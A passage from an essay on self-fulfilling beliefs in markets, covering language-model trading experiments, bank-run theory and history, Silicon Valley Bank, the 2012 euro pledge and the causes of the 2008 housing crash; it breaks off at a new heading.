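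In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had 14 language models trade a share with a constant fundamental value in an auction similar to Smith's. The models expected recent price movements to continue. Bubbles shrank when prompts told the models to resist such habits and grew when prompts told them to indulge them. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could use such prompts to steady markets. That would be harder outside the laboratory, where firms write their own prompts and, as GPT-5 Mini's earnings show, a trader who holds back may earn less.

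Three differences in design explain much of the disagreement among these studies. GPT-4 forecast only one round ahead, whereas the 15 models in the later study forecast two, and the longer horizon makes trends accelerate. The models also differed in ability, and some could produce bubbles only when allowed to reason at length. The third difference is whether a market used copies of one model or a mix. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a market of copies may repeat that model's tendencies, good or bad, in nearly every run. A mixed market is closer to real trading, and its results are harder to predict.

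### From the laboratory to the S&P 500

Hommes has applied the same idea to real share prices, using a model with two types of investor. It measures how far the price of the S&P 500 index, relative to its dividends, is from a constant fundamental level. Fundamentalists expect the gap to shrink and trend followers expect it to grow. Hommes and a colleague, Daan in 't Veld, fitted the model to quarterly data from 1950 to 2012 and estimated that

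fundamentalists expect next gap = 0.953 × last gap,

trend followers expect next gap = 1.035 × last gap.

If the last gap was 20, fundamentalists expect the next to be about 19 and trend followers about 21. Investors move towards whichever approach has been more profitable, giving the latest quarter about a fifth of the weight in that comparison. According to the estimates, fundamentalists made up between 25 and 90 per cent of investors until the 1990s. During the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, trend followers dominated for several quarters, and the gap tended to grow by itself. In the 2008 crisis most investors were fundamentalists, and their expectation that prices would fall back reinforced the decline.

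The model gives a plausible account of the dot-com boom, but it cannot prove that prices were wrong because it assumes that the proper ratio of price to dividends never changes. If investors required a lower return in the 1990s because they thought shares had become safer, some of the gap between prices and the model's fundamental value was not an error. Bao and colleagues show that the size of the gap also depends on how fundamental value is calculated. From 1950 to 2012, the S&P 500 was off its fundamental value by an average of 40 per cent under one standard formula and 19 per cent under another. Their laboratory markets were off by a similar amount, 9.5 to 36 per cent, but this does not show that the errors had the same cause.

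Laboratory markets can show that participants' errors sometimes fail to cancel out even when everyone has the same accurate information and is rewarded for accuracy. They can also show what happens when only the sign or strength of the feedback changes. They are much less useful for estimating how often real markets have bubbles, because the frequency of bubbles in the laboratory depends on design choices such as the robots, the ceiling and the number of rounds.

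The laboratory markets also lack some of the forces that might correct a real price. An investor who thinks a real share is too cheap can buy it and live on the dividends for 20 years, whatever others forecast, while someone in a learning-to-forecast market earns money only by predicting the next price or two. Companies can also issue new shares when the price is high, which works like building in the housing experiment. But the laboratory may understate the strength of positive feedback. Its interest rate is 5 per cent a round, so 1/1.05, or about 95 per cent, of a change in the expected price passes into today's price. If a round were a month and the monthly rate were 0.4 per cent, the figure would be 99.6 per cent, and a wrong belief about the price would be almost entirely self-fulfilling.

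## Can fear alone break a sound bank or government?

Merton's invented bank was sound until a rumour ruined it. A real bank fails from fear alone only if its assets would have been enough to pay everyone had depositors not rushed to withdraw. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), the American economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how sensible depositors could ruin such a bank without being mistaken about its assets.

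Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1 in a bank. The bank has made loans that will be worth $110 in a year, but it would get only $80 if it had to sell them today. Anyone who withdraws today gets $1 until the money runs out, and those who wait share whatever is left in a year. To raise $1 today, the bank has to sell loans that would have been worth about $1.38 in a year. The table shows the choice facing one depositor.

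| Other depositors who withdraw | What she gets if she waits | What she gets if she withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.10 | $1.00 |
| 20 | $1.03 | $1.00 |
| 50 | $0.83 | $1.00 |
| 99 | nothing | $0.80 on average |

Waiting is best if the others wait, and running is best if the others run. The balance tips when 27 others withdraw.

The bank therefore has two stable fixed points, one in which everyone waits and one in which everyone runs. Even an analyst who knew everything about the loans could not predict whether the bank would pay $1.10 or collapse. Muth's assumption that people expect what the correct theory predicts does not determine which outcome occurs, because the theory allows both.

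Diamond and Dybvig suggested that depositors might decide whether to run based on anything they can all see, such as a poor earnings report, a run on another bank, a gloomy government forecast or even sunspots. To predict a run, a forecaster would have to know which signal depositors were watching. The chance of a run has to be fairly small, because nobody would deposit money if they were sure the bank would suffer one.

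The bank could remove the danger by promising only 80 cents to anyone who withdraws today, since it could then pay everybody. But the account would no longer be much use to a customer with an emergency. The bank could instead announce that it will stop paying after 20 withdrawals. The other 80 depositors would be sure of $1.03 each and would have no reason to run. This works if the bank knows how many people really need their money. If 25 do, it turns five of them away.

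Government insurance avoids this problem. In the simplest version of the model, depositors who believe the government's promise to repay them don't run, so the government never has to pay.

### Nearly 4,000 runs

If a forced sale always brings in 80/110 of a loan's value, fear alone can break the bank only when its loans would be worth between $100 and $137.50 if held. Below $100 it cannot repay its depositors even if they wait, and above $137.50 it could pay everyone today. The rival view is that few of the banks that failed in runs were in this range, and that most were already insolvent.

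To test this, the economists Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner compiled a list of American bank runs from 1863 to 1934, before federal deposit insurance took full effect, for their New York Fed staff report *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026). They used keyword searches and language models to narrow 372 million newspaper articles to 269,000 about banks in distress. Other models then grouped these articles into episodes. For national banks, which had federal charters, the list included about 95 per cent of the events in four hand-compiled lists.

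They found 3,984 runs, of which 2,074 did not end in failure. They scored each national bank's health from its published accounts, using only earlier data to decide which figures mattered. A run raised the chance of failure by 59 percentage points for the weakest tenth of banks and by about 10 points for the strongest tenth. Even the 10-point estimate may be too high, because fraud or recent losses may not show up in the accounts.

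The runs most like the one in Merton's parable are 53 runs on national banks that newspapers blamed on a specific falsehood or misunderstanding. In one, in Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered to watch a famous boxer deposit his money, and passers-by mistook it for a run and started a real one. The 53 runs raised the chance of failure by only 11 percentage points, and did not raise it for the healthiest third of banks. One bank that failed, in Clovis, New Mexico, had been the subject of a "false rumor", but its depositors eventually recovered only 29 per cent of their money, so it had probably been insolvent all along.

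With only 53 runs, the evidence is limited. If a third of them hit healthy banks and none of those banks failed, the true failure rate for healthy banks could still be as high as 15 per cent. Some healthy banks also borrowed from other banks or displayed truckloads of cash, and 28 per cent of the national banks that survived a run closed temporarily. The record therefore shows that fear rarely broke sound banks that had these defences, but not what would have happened without them. After the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, most runs on national banks ended in failure. The Fed may have prevented runs on sound banks, leaving only runs on banks that could not be saved, or it may have displaced the private arrangements that used to save banks.

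### What the failed banks were worth

Another way to check whether a failed bank was sound is to see how much its creditors recovered. In *Bank Failures*, a review, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) report that the assets of national banks that failed between 1865 and 1934 covered an average of 75 per cent of what the banks owed. Where depositors had withdrawn heavily before the failure, the average was 72 per cent.

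Closing a bank can destroy value, which makes these figures hard to interpret. A bank whose receiver collects $85 for every $100 owed was already insolvent if closing it destroyed no value. But if the closure destroyed 20 per cent of the assets' value, they had been worth about $106 and the bank was solvent. Under the first assumption, 8 per cent of failures before deposit insurance involved a run on a solvent bank, and under the second, 22 per cent did. Correia and colleagues consider both assumptions extreme, so the true share probably lies between these two figures.

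Bank examiners blamed runs or a shortage of cash for fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures, most of them before 1929. The Great Depression may be an exception, because at its height more banks failed than one would have predicted from their accounts. Milton Friedman called the Bank of United States, which collapsed in December 1930, a "perfectly good bank" ruined by a run. Historians later found that it had lent heavily on property and hidden its weaknesses, and that examiners knew of its problems well before it failed.

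Most runs that ended in failure seem to have brought down banks that were already insolvent. But 8 to 22 per cent is not negligible. A run can also determine when an insolvent bank fails, because such a bank can stay open for years if its depositors are not paying attention.

### Slightly different information

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, all depositors know the same facts and know that the others know them. In later models by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin and by Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner, each depositor has a slightly different private estimate of what the bank's assets are worth. This small change can reduce the two possible outcomes to one.

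At the example bank, a depositor who estimates the loans at $98 withdraws whatever the others do. One who estimates $101 expects many others to have estimates below $100 and withdraw, so she does too. That gives someone with an estimate of $102 a reason to withdraw, and so on upwards. Similarly, someone who estimates $140 can safely wait, which makes waiting safer for someone at $137, and so on downwards. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff. A depositor at the cutoff has no idea how many others will withdraw, so she treats every share from none to all as equally likely. With these numbers, the cutoff is about $127, the loan value at which waiting and withdrawing pay her the same on average.

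A bank whose loans are worth $115 therefore fails, although it would have survived if everyone had waited. A bank whose loans are worth $130 survives. So fear can break a sound bank, but only a fairly weak one, and a forecaster who knows the cutoff can predict which banks will fail. This account combines the two views and fits the finding that weak banks fail far more often in runs. It fits less well with the 2,074 runs that banks survived, because in the standard versions of these models a run always destroys the bank. Those runs are easier to explain if depositors cannot tell weak banks from strong ones and run on both after bad news. Consistent with this, a run on a national bank was 14 percentage points less likely to end in failure if another bank in the same city had also suffered one.

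The single outcome also requires people to rely on their private estimates. If a public announcement is so precise that everyone ignores their own information, both outcomes become possible again. A well-publicized forecast could therefore make it harder to predict whether a bank will fail.

Historically, banks' financial accounts were a good guide to which banks were vulnerable, but a poor guide to when depositors would panic. Using accounts alone, Correia and colleagues' model rated a national bank that failed within a year as riskier than one that did not 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For runs, the figure was only 69 per cent, rising to 80 when they added news about the economy and other local banks. Even in the weakest tenth of banks, only about 1.1 per cent suffered a run in a given year.

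### Silicon Valley Bank

The runs of 2007 and 2008 mostly hit lenders outside ordinary banking, but in March 2023 depositors ran on ordinary American banks. One was Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve. Most of the bank's deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year on $100 sells for about $80 once new bonds pay 4 per cent.

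A bank that holds such a bond until it matures still gets its $100 back. Whether Silicon Valley Bank was solvent therefore depended partly on its depositors. If they left their money there for years at low interest, the bank could hold its bonds until they repaid in full. If they demanded the new market rate, the bank would pay more in interest than it earned.

Fortune (2023) reports that investors knew about Silicon Valley Bank's unrealized losses by November 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion, mainly by selling shares. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, about a fifth of the bank's assets, and the bank expected even larger withdrawals on 10 March, the day it failed (figures from Fox Business, *Silicon Valley Bank*). Fear alone did not break the bank, because the losses were real,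 but they became urgent only after an announcement that all the large depositors saw at once.

Comparisons with other banks suggest that Silicon Valley Bank's reliance on uninsured deposits contributed more to its failure than its unrealized losses did. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* cites a study in which 10 per cent of banks had larger unrealized losses than Silicon Valley Bank, but only 1 per cent had a larger share of uninsured deposits.

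In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used confidential payments data to look for other runs that week. They counted a run when a bank's net outflow on one day was more than five standard deviations above its usual level. Of 624 banks, 22 suffered a run, and only two of them failed. The withdrawals came mostly from a few very large depositors, with almost no sign of ordinary households joining in. Nineteen banks had runs on Monday 13 March, even though the government had guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks the day before. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's blog, reports that the outflows stopped on 14 March.

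Banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits were more likely to suffer a run, as the solvency view predicts, but many equally weak banks did not suffer one. Publicly traded banks had a 7.5 per cent chance of a run and private ones 1.0 per cent, and the gap remained after Cipriani and colleagues allowed for other differences. Every depositor can see a falling share price, so the gap is some evidence that depositors were watching each other as well as the banks' accounts. The banks that survived a run borrowed instead of selling bonds at a loss. By the end of June they had typically recovered their deposits, but had to pay higher interest.

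Social media may have spread the alarm. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) found that the third of banks discussed most on Twitter before the run lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value during it. But share prices are a poor measure of withdrawals. Cipriani and colleagues found that only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20 per cent suffered a run. Large depositors could move money by electronic transfer long before Twitter, as they did in the run on Continental Illinois in 1984.

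### Governments and the 2012 pledge

Diamond and Dybvig noted that a company can face the same kind of run if it pays for long-term projects with short-term loans. A government can too, because governments usually repay old bonds by selling new ones.

Suppose a government owes 120 per cent of a year's national output, output grows by 1 per cent a year including inflation, and voters will accept a budget surplus, before interest, of at most 4 per cent of output. To stop the debt growing relative to output, the surplus must equal 1.2 times the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. If lenders trust the government and charge 3 per cent, it needs a surplus of 2.4 per cent, which is within the limit. If they fear default and charge 7 per cent, it needs 7.2 per cent and cannot stabilise the debt. Lenders can therefore be proved right whether they expect repayment or default. Such a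 crisis develops more slowly than a bank run, however. If a seventh of the debt falls due each year, the higher rate costs only about 0.7 per cent of output in the first year, so lenders have time to change their minds.

Italy and Spain were in a similar position during the euro crisis. After Greece revealed in 2009 that its deficits were much larger than it had reported, investors sold the bonds of several euro-area governments. By late July 2012 Spain's ten-year bonds yielded more than 7.5 per cent. On 26 July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, told investors in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank announced that it would buy unlimited amounts of government bonds with one to three years left to run, if the governments accepted conditions from the euro area's rescue fund.

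The pledge was meant to defeat a public forecast that these governments would default or leave the euro. By the end of the year Spain's ten-year yield was about 5.3 per cent, and Italy's had fallen from above 6.5 to about 4.5. The ECB never bought any bonds under the programme. This is what we would expect from Diamond and Dybvig's argument about insurance if fear had been driving yields up.

The economists Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji argued that panic had driven up borrowing costs. Spain had owed less than Britain relative to its output but paid far more to borrow, which De Grauwe explained by Britain having a central bank that could always buy its bonds. He and Ji also found that after the pledge yields fell most where they had been highest, although government debts were still growing. Spain's debt rose from about 70 per cent of output in 2011 to about 100 per cent in 2014, so an improvement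 in its public finances cannot explain the fall. In 2014 Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza estimated from market movements around the ECB's announcements that the announcements had cut two-year yields in Italy and Spain by about 2 percentage points, while German and French yields did not change.

These findings are good evidence that the pledge lowered yields, but weaker evidence that panic had raised them. A guarantee makes a bond more valuable even when the risk of default is real. Suppose a bond has a 20 per cent chance of losing half its value, so it is worth $90 instead of $100. If a rich guarantor promises to cover half of any loss, the bond is worth $95. Its yield falls, although the borrower is no safer and the guarantor has not yet paid anything. Investors may likewise have expected the ECB to bear some of the losses in a default, at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere.

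Other policies also helped. European leaders had agreed in June 2012 to supervise banks jointly, and had offered Spain up to €100 billion to rescue its banks. Ireland's ten-year yields had fallen by more than half in the year before Draghi spoke. Some fears were justified, since private holders of Greek bonds had lost more than half of the bonds' face value in March 2012.

Spain and Italy were most plausibly in the middle range, weak enough for fear to matter and sound enough for a pledge to work. But this interpretation relies partly on the outcome. If Spain had defaulted in 2013, many people would have concluded that it had been insolvent all along.

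### Data that would settle it

To learn how often belief alone causes a failure, researchers need to measure beliefs separately from the facts. Bank records and surveys could show what each depositor knew, what she expected the others to do, and when she withdrew. Correia and colleagues describe one study of this kind, which used depositors' records from Greece after the debt crisis of 2014–15. It attributed about two thirds of withdrawals to worsening conditions and the rest to the added incentive to run when others might. Because withdrawals don't always cause a bank to fail, researchers would also need to know which banks would have survived without the remaining third.

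To tell whether fear alone broke a sound bank, researchers need to estimate what its assets would have been worth without the run. Examiners could value a random sample of banks every quarter and seal the results so that they could not affect depositors. If one of those banks later suffered a run, researchers could compare its sealed valuation with its debts. False rumours would be the most useful cases because they change beliefs without changing the assets, but researchers would need several hundred of them at banks that examiners had already valued.

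There are too few government debt crises to analyse in this way. Better evidence might come from events that changed the odds that the ECB could keep its pledge, but not any government's finances. In February 2014 Germany's constitutional court expressed doubt that the programme was legal, and in June 2015 the European Court of Justice upheld it. The moves in Spanish and Italian yields on those days would suggest how much yields still depended on the pledge, but not whether investors valued it for calming a panic or for sharing losses. To tell those apart, researchers would need investors' estimates, from before and after the pledge, of the chance of default and the share of their money they would get back in one. The estimated chance of default should have dropped if the pledge worked by ending a panic, whereas investors should mainly have expected to recover more if it worked by sharing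 losses.

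## What caused the crash of 2008, and could it have been forecast?

The crisis of 2008 combined a fall in house prices with a run on lenders. American house prices, adjusted for inflation, rose by nearly 80 per cent between 1997 and 2006 and had lost more than two thirds of that gain by 2012, according to *The 2000s Housing Cycle With 2020 Hindsight* (Chodorow-Reich, Guren and McQuade, 2022). During the boom, lenders made many subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. They sold most of these loans to firms that pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. These claims are called mortgage-backed securities. Investment banks held large amounts of them, paid for with money borrowed for as little as a day.

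When house prices stopped rising, more subprime borrowers defaulted. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could not value their mortgage securities, and many lenders stopped making short-term loans to firms that might hold similar securities. The Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase take over the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008. Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, failed on 15 September, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG the next day. Credit then became scarce far beyond housing. American unemployment rose from 5 per cent at the end of 2007 to 10 per cent in October 2009.

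### Credit and collateral

Soros blames the crash on a mistake that he thinks lenders make in every property boom. They lend a share of a house's value and assume their lending doesn't affect that value. But easier loans let buyers bid more, which raises the value and makes the next, larger loan look safe.

Suppose a town has a fixed number of houses, and every buyer has $40,000 in savings and bids as much as she can. Lenders offer loans of 80 per cent of what similar houses sold for the year before. If that price was $200,000, they lend $160,000, buyers add their savings, and the price stays the same. Lenders then raise the share to 90 per cent, and three years later they become afraid and cut it to 70 per cent.

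| Year | Share lent | Loan | House price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 | 90% | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| 2 | 90% | $198,000 | $238,000 |
| 3 | 90% | $214,200 | $254,200 |
| 4 | 70% | $177,900 | $217,900 |
| 5 | 70% | $152,600 | $192,600 |

The lenders' records look excellent during the boom. A buyer from year 1 who loses her job in year 2 can sell the house for $238,000 and repay her $180,000 loan. Her loan is by then only 76 per cent of the house's value, so it looks safer than the loans that lenders used to make. If lenders continued to lend 90 per cent, the price would keep rising towards a new fixed point of $400,000.

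In the bust, the loop pushes prices down. By year 5, someone who bought in year 3 owes $214,200 on a house worth $192,600. If she cannot pay, the lender loses money and has good reason to lend less, and less lending lowers prices again.

Real buyers do not all bid to their limit, and builders add houses when prices rise, so the real loop was weaker. But foreclosures made the fall in prices worse. Lenders who take over houses from defaulting owners put them up for sale, which lowers the price of other houses, so more owners owe more than their houses are worth. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues need this spiral in their model to explain why prices fell so steeply.

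### Risk models and the loans they encouraged

Investors judged mortgage securities largely by credit ratings, which depended on statistical models of default. In a $100 million pool of mortgages, for example, senior investors might lose nothing until losses pass $20 million. If house prices are rising, perhaps 10 per cent of the loans default and the lender loses a fifth of each, so the pool loses $2 million. If prices fall everywhere, 40 per cent might default and the lender might lose 55 per cent of each, so the pool loses $22 million. A model fitted only to years of rising prices would make the senior claims look almost perfectly safe.

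High ratings brought in money from cautious investors, which funded more mortgages. The extra lending supported house prices, which kept defaults low in the data that modellers used next. So the models helped to produce the low defaults that seemed to confirm them, much as traders who used the Black-Scholes formula helped to make option prices fit it.

The economists Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig found direct evidence in 2015 that selling loans made default models less accurate. They fitted a model to mortgages from the late 1990s, when lenders kept more of their loans. The model underpredicted defaults on later mortgages, especially for borrowers whose paperwork revealed least about them. A lender that sells a loan has less reason than one that keeps it to check things the buyer won't see, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. As lenders sold more loans, borrowers with the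 same figures on their applications therefore became riskier.

Other evidence suggests that the worst mistake was the forecast of house prices, which went into the loss models as an assumption, rather than the models themselves. In 2012 the economists Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen pointed to an August 2005 forecast by analysts at Lehman Brothers, who calculated that a pool of subprime loans would lose about 17 per cent if house prices fell by 5 per cent a year for three years. The analysts knew that such a fall would be disastrous, but they gave this "meltdown" a probability of only 5 per cent. The real fall was about twice as deep as the one in their scenario.

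### More credit or more optimism?

Economists who blame credit supply think that lenders became willing to lend more for reasons of their own, and that this pushed house prices up. The best-known evidence comes from Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, who compared US ZIP codes in 2009. Those where many people had low credit scores in 1996 had faster growth in mortgages and house prices from 2002 to 2005, although incomes there grew more slowly. If people had borrowed more because they were better off, lending should have grown fastest where incomes did.

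Mian and Sufi's later study, *Credit Supply and Housing Speculation* (2018), uses the sudden growth in 2003 of the market for mortgage securities without government backing. This growth gave more money to lenders that did not rely on ordinary deposits. Areas where these lenders were already important then had a much larger rise in lending and house prices, followed by a collapse.

*What Drove the 2003–2006 House Price Boom and Subsequent Collapse?* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2018) made a wider comparison, testing four measures of credit supply and three of speculation, such as the share of buyers who did not live in the house. To rule out regional booms, it compared ZIP codes within the same metropolitan area. Two of the credit measures, the share of subprime lending and the market share of lenders with a record of misreporting, were associated with larger price rises in 2003–2006 and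 larger falls in 2007–2010. None of the speculation measures was associated with both. The version published in 2021 reached the same conclusion.

Comparing ZIP codes within a city is a good way to detect local differences in lending, but it cannot rule out optimism shared across the city. If everybody in Phoenix became optimistic at once, prices would rise throughout the city, and the differences between its ZIP codes would not show why.

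Foote, Gerardi and Willen think the main cause was a belief shared by lenders, investors and buyers that house prices would keep rising, which led to cheap mortgages. A 2014 study by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong supports them. It examined the homes of about 400 managers who worked with mortgage securities. People who expected a crash would have sold their homes or avoided buying in 2004–2006, but these managers did neither. Borrowing was also not limited to poor neighbourhoods. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Crises in the Housing Market* points out that borrowers with good credit accounted for a significant share of defaults in the bust.

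In 2020, Greg Kaplan, Kurt Mitman and Giovanni Violante published the most influential model on this side. In it, changes in beliefs about future demand for housing account for most of the boom and bust in house prices, and looser lending accounts for almost none. This result depends heavily on how willing landlords are to sell. When easier credit lets tenants buy, landlords in the model readily sell to them, so more people own homes but prices barely move. If landlords were less willing to sell, the new buyers would have to outbid each other and prices would rise more. Daniel Greenwald and Adam Guren estimated in 2021 that the real market is closer to this second case, and that credit conditions explain between 34 and 55 per cent of the rise in house prices relative to rents.

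Studies of national data have not settled whether expectations or credit mattered more in the housing boom either. In *Inferring Expectations from Observables*, Ben-David, Towbin and Weber (2019) used vacant homes as a measure of optimism, since builders who expect higher prices build before there is demand for the homes, and concluded that expectations were a prime factor in the boom. In *Drivers of the Great Housing Boom-Bust*, Cox and Ludvigson used direct measures of both beliefs and credit conditions, and found that credit explained a large part of the growth in prices. The country had only one such boom, so the results depend heavily on how researchers measure each cause.

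The two explanations also depend on each other. According to the abstract of the 2022 version of Mian and Sufi's *Credit Supply and Housing Speculation*, a small group of speculators drove the rise in sales where credit expanded most. Buyers became more optimistic during the boom, while pessimism grew among the general public. Optimists need loans to bid up house prices, and pessimists have no easy way to bet that prices will fall. This fits Soros's claim that a bubble needs both a real trend and a mistaken belief about it.

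### The part of the boom that came back

The recovery in house prices after 2012 changes the interpretation of the boom. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that the places where prices rose most before 2006 also had the largest falls and then the largest recoveries. For each extra percentage point that a ZIP code gained in the boom, it lost about half a point more in the bust, but it still gained about 0.8 of a point more over the whole period from 1997 to 2019.

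Chodorow-Reich and colleagues conclude that the housing boom was not a pure bubble, because it began with real improvements in cities, such as better wages and more demand for scarce land in city centres. Buyers then overreacted to the good news, and foreclosures later pushed prices too low. In their model, the cycle would have been much milder if interest rates had been near 1980s levels, because low rates make current prices depend more on expectations of the distant future.

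This weakens the idea that credit caused most of the boom, since a burst of reckless lending that ended in 2007 cannot explain high prices in 2019. It fits Soros's account better, because the trend behind the boom was real. But it also means someone who called American houses overpriced in 2003 was wrong in many cities, even over the long run.

### The panic

Subprime losses alone look too small to have caused the worst recession since the 1930s. Gary Gorton, an economist who specializes in banking panics, attributes the difference to a run on short-term loans to financial firms. In one kind of short-term loan, called repo, a firm borrows overnight and hands over bonds as security. Suppose a firm holds $100 billion of bonds and can borrow $98 billion against them. If lenders become nervous and will lend only $80 billion, the firm must find $18 billion by the next morning, probably by selling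 bonds. Other firms are selling too, so prices fall and lenders ask for still more security. This is the same loop as the one in housing, but it takes days instead of years.

Gorton emphasizes that the lenders had treated these loans like cash and had never needed to study the bonds. After the first subprime losses, they could not tell who held the bad bonds, so they refused to lend to nearly everybody. Later losses suggest that much of the fear was excessive. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in 2018 that top-rated mortgage securities without government backing had lost an average of 2.3 per cent by 2013. However, government rescues helped keep that figure low, so it does not show what would have happened without them.

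Bernanke (2018), in *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit*, compared the panic with the damage that falling house prices did to households and banks. He condensed 75 daily financial series for 2006–2012 into four measures. Two represent the panic (short-term funding and credit other than mortgages), and two represent weakened balance sheets (housing and the solvency of banks). He then tested whether each pair improved forecasts of the economy based on its own recent past. In the table, a value near 1 means that a pair helped no more than random numbers would, and a value above about 3 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

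| Monthly figure | Panic | Balance sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Output (GDP) | 3.58 | 0.25 |
| Unemployment | 7.67 | 1.69 |
| Retail sales | 9.19 | 1.77 |
| Housing starts | 1.37 | 1.50 |

Bernanke concluded that the panic was the main reason the recession became so deep. He led the Federal Reserve during the crisis, and this finding supports the rescues he arranged. He also acknowledged that balance sheets mattered, partly because the housing bust set off the panic.

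Two economists thought the role of the financial panic in the Great Recession had been overstated. Krugman (2018) could not see how the financial shock had reduced spending enough to explain the recession. Bruegel's *Financial panic and the Great Recession* summarizes a reply by Dean Baker, who argued that the main cause was the end of the housing bubble. Measures of panic could also rise before a recession that panic did not cause, because investors who expect a slump demand higher interest on risky loans.

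In 2014 Gabriel Chodorow-Reich compared companies that had borrowed from banks the crisis hit hard with similar companies that had borrowed from healthier banks. Both groups faced the same recession, but the companies that had borrowed from the harder-hit banks cut more jobs. He attributed between a third and a half of the jobs lost at small and medium-sized firms in the year after Lehman's failure to the loss of credit. In the same year, Mian and Sufi found that counties where housing wealth fell most lost more jobs in businesses that depend on local customers. The housing collapse therefore raised unemployment by reducing both credit and household spending, but the size of each effect is still in dispute.

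### Fama's reading

Eugene Fama rejects the idea that a bubble burst. In interviews after the crisis, he argued that share prices fell because investors saw a recession coming. On this view, the weak economy then left people with the riskiest mortgages unable to pay, and the financial turmoil was a symptom of the recession. He added that economists do not know what causes recessions, so they should not be surprised that nobody forecast this one.

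The dates fit his theory for shares but not for houses. American share prices peaked in October 2007 and the recession began that December, which is the order his theory predicts. But house prices peaked in the second quarter of 2006, and by the spring of 2007 subprime lenders were failing while unemployment was still below 5 per cent. Borrowers were defaulting in large numbers before the economy turned down. The comparisons between companies with healthy and unhealthy banks also count against treating the turmoil as a mere symptom.

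Fama has a point that a housing bust did not have to end in a crash. House prices in Australia and Canada also rose steeply but did not collapse as American prices did. In *Housing Policy, Monetary Policy, and the Great Recession*, Sumner and Erdmann (2020) also dispute that a housing bubble made the recession inevitable. If they are right, even a perfect forecast of house prices in 2005 would have been of little use in predicting unemployment in 2009.

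### Soros's super-bubble

Soros thinks the housing bubble set off the collapse of a much larger one, which had been growing since about 1980. Whenever a crisis threatened the growth of credit, as in 1982 and 1998, governments and central banks rescued the system. He regards each rescue as a test that the boom survived. Lenders came to believe that markets would always recover, and did not see that the rescues had caused the earlier recoveries.

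American households owed about half of a year's national output in 1980 and nearly all of it by 2007. But the interest rate on an ordinary mortgage fell from above 16 per cent to about 6 over the same period, which by itself would have led people to borrow more. A handful of crises in one country is too few to tell how much they would have borrowed without the rescues. The link between the rescues and the borrowing is the weakest part of Soros's account. The loop between credit and house prices is much better supported, because comparisons between ZIP codes provide good evidence for it.

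### Does the surprise count for or against efficient markets?

Bernanke separates two failures of forecasting. Many economists had worried about high house prices and careless lending, but almost none foresaw a run on the whole financial system. Once the crisis had begun, they underestimated the damage. The Federal Reserve's forecasts of unemployment for 2009 were too low even in scenarios that assumed extreme financial stress. He thinks only the second failure calls for new economics. He compares the first to a bridge collapse, which should lead engineers to improve their inspections rather than doubt physics.

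Robert Lucas denied in *The Economist* in 2009 that economists had failed by not forecasting the crash. He argued that investors would act at once on any reliable forecast of a crash, bringing the crash forward, so nobody can have such a forecast a week ahead.

That defence shows only that the surprise does not refute the hypothesis. Kopec's likelihood ratio compares the chance that a crash will surprise most people under each view. That chance is close to one if markets are efficient. It is also close to one if Soros is right, because booms can pass many tests before they fail. The ratio is therefore about one, and the surprise is not evidence for either side. Evidence on whether prices before the crash reflected what people already knew about the risk could distinguish between the two views.

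Pessimists had trouble making prices reflect what they knew. Houses are hard to sell short, and investors had no standard contract for betting against subprime securities until 2005. A few then used it, among them the hedge fund manager John Paulson, whose firm made about $15 billion in 2007. His success shows that a profitable forecast was possible, but with thousands of funds making different bets, some were likely to be right by chance.

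Knowing about the danger did not make it easy to act. In July 2007 Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, said that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". Soros takes this as a sign of the twilight stage in his boom-bust model. Prince was talking about loans for company takeovers, but mortgage lenders faced the same pressure. A bank that stopped lending in 2004 would have lost customers to its rivals for two or three years before events proved it right.

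### Soros's record

Soros says his framework enabled him to anticipate the crisis of 2008. He saw early how severe it would become, which most forecasters missed, but he did not forecast its start. In January 2008 he wrote in the *Financial Times* that it was the worst market crisis in sixty years, and he published a book on it that spring, months before Lehman failed. By January, however, house prices had been falling for well over a year, and the run on short-term lending had begun five months earlier.

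Soros's other warnings were less accurate. In the autumn of 1987 he expected a crash in Japan rather than the United States. American shares crashed in October and his fund lost heavily, while the Japanese boom lasted until the end of 1989. In 1998 he forecast a collapse of the world economy that never came. His fund bet against internet shares in 1999 and lost hundreds of millions of dollars as they kept rising. It then bought technology shares, and lost again when they fell in 2000. In January 2016 he said that markets reminded him of 2008, but American shares ended that year higher.

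These are only the best-known cases, so they can't give a reliable success rate. In them, Soros was often right that prices were no longer justified by earnings, as in Japan and with internet shares, but often wrong about when that would matter. His own theory leads one to expect these timing errors because it gives no way of knowing which test a boom will fail, and this makes it a poor forecasting tool.

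### Do steep price rises predict crashes?

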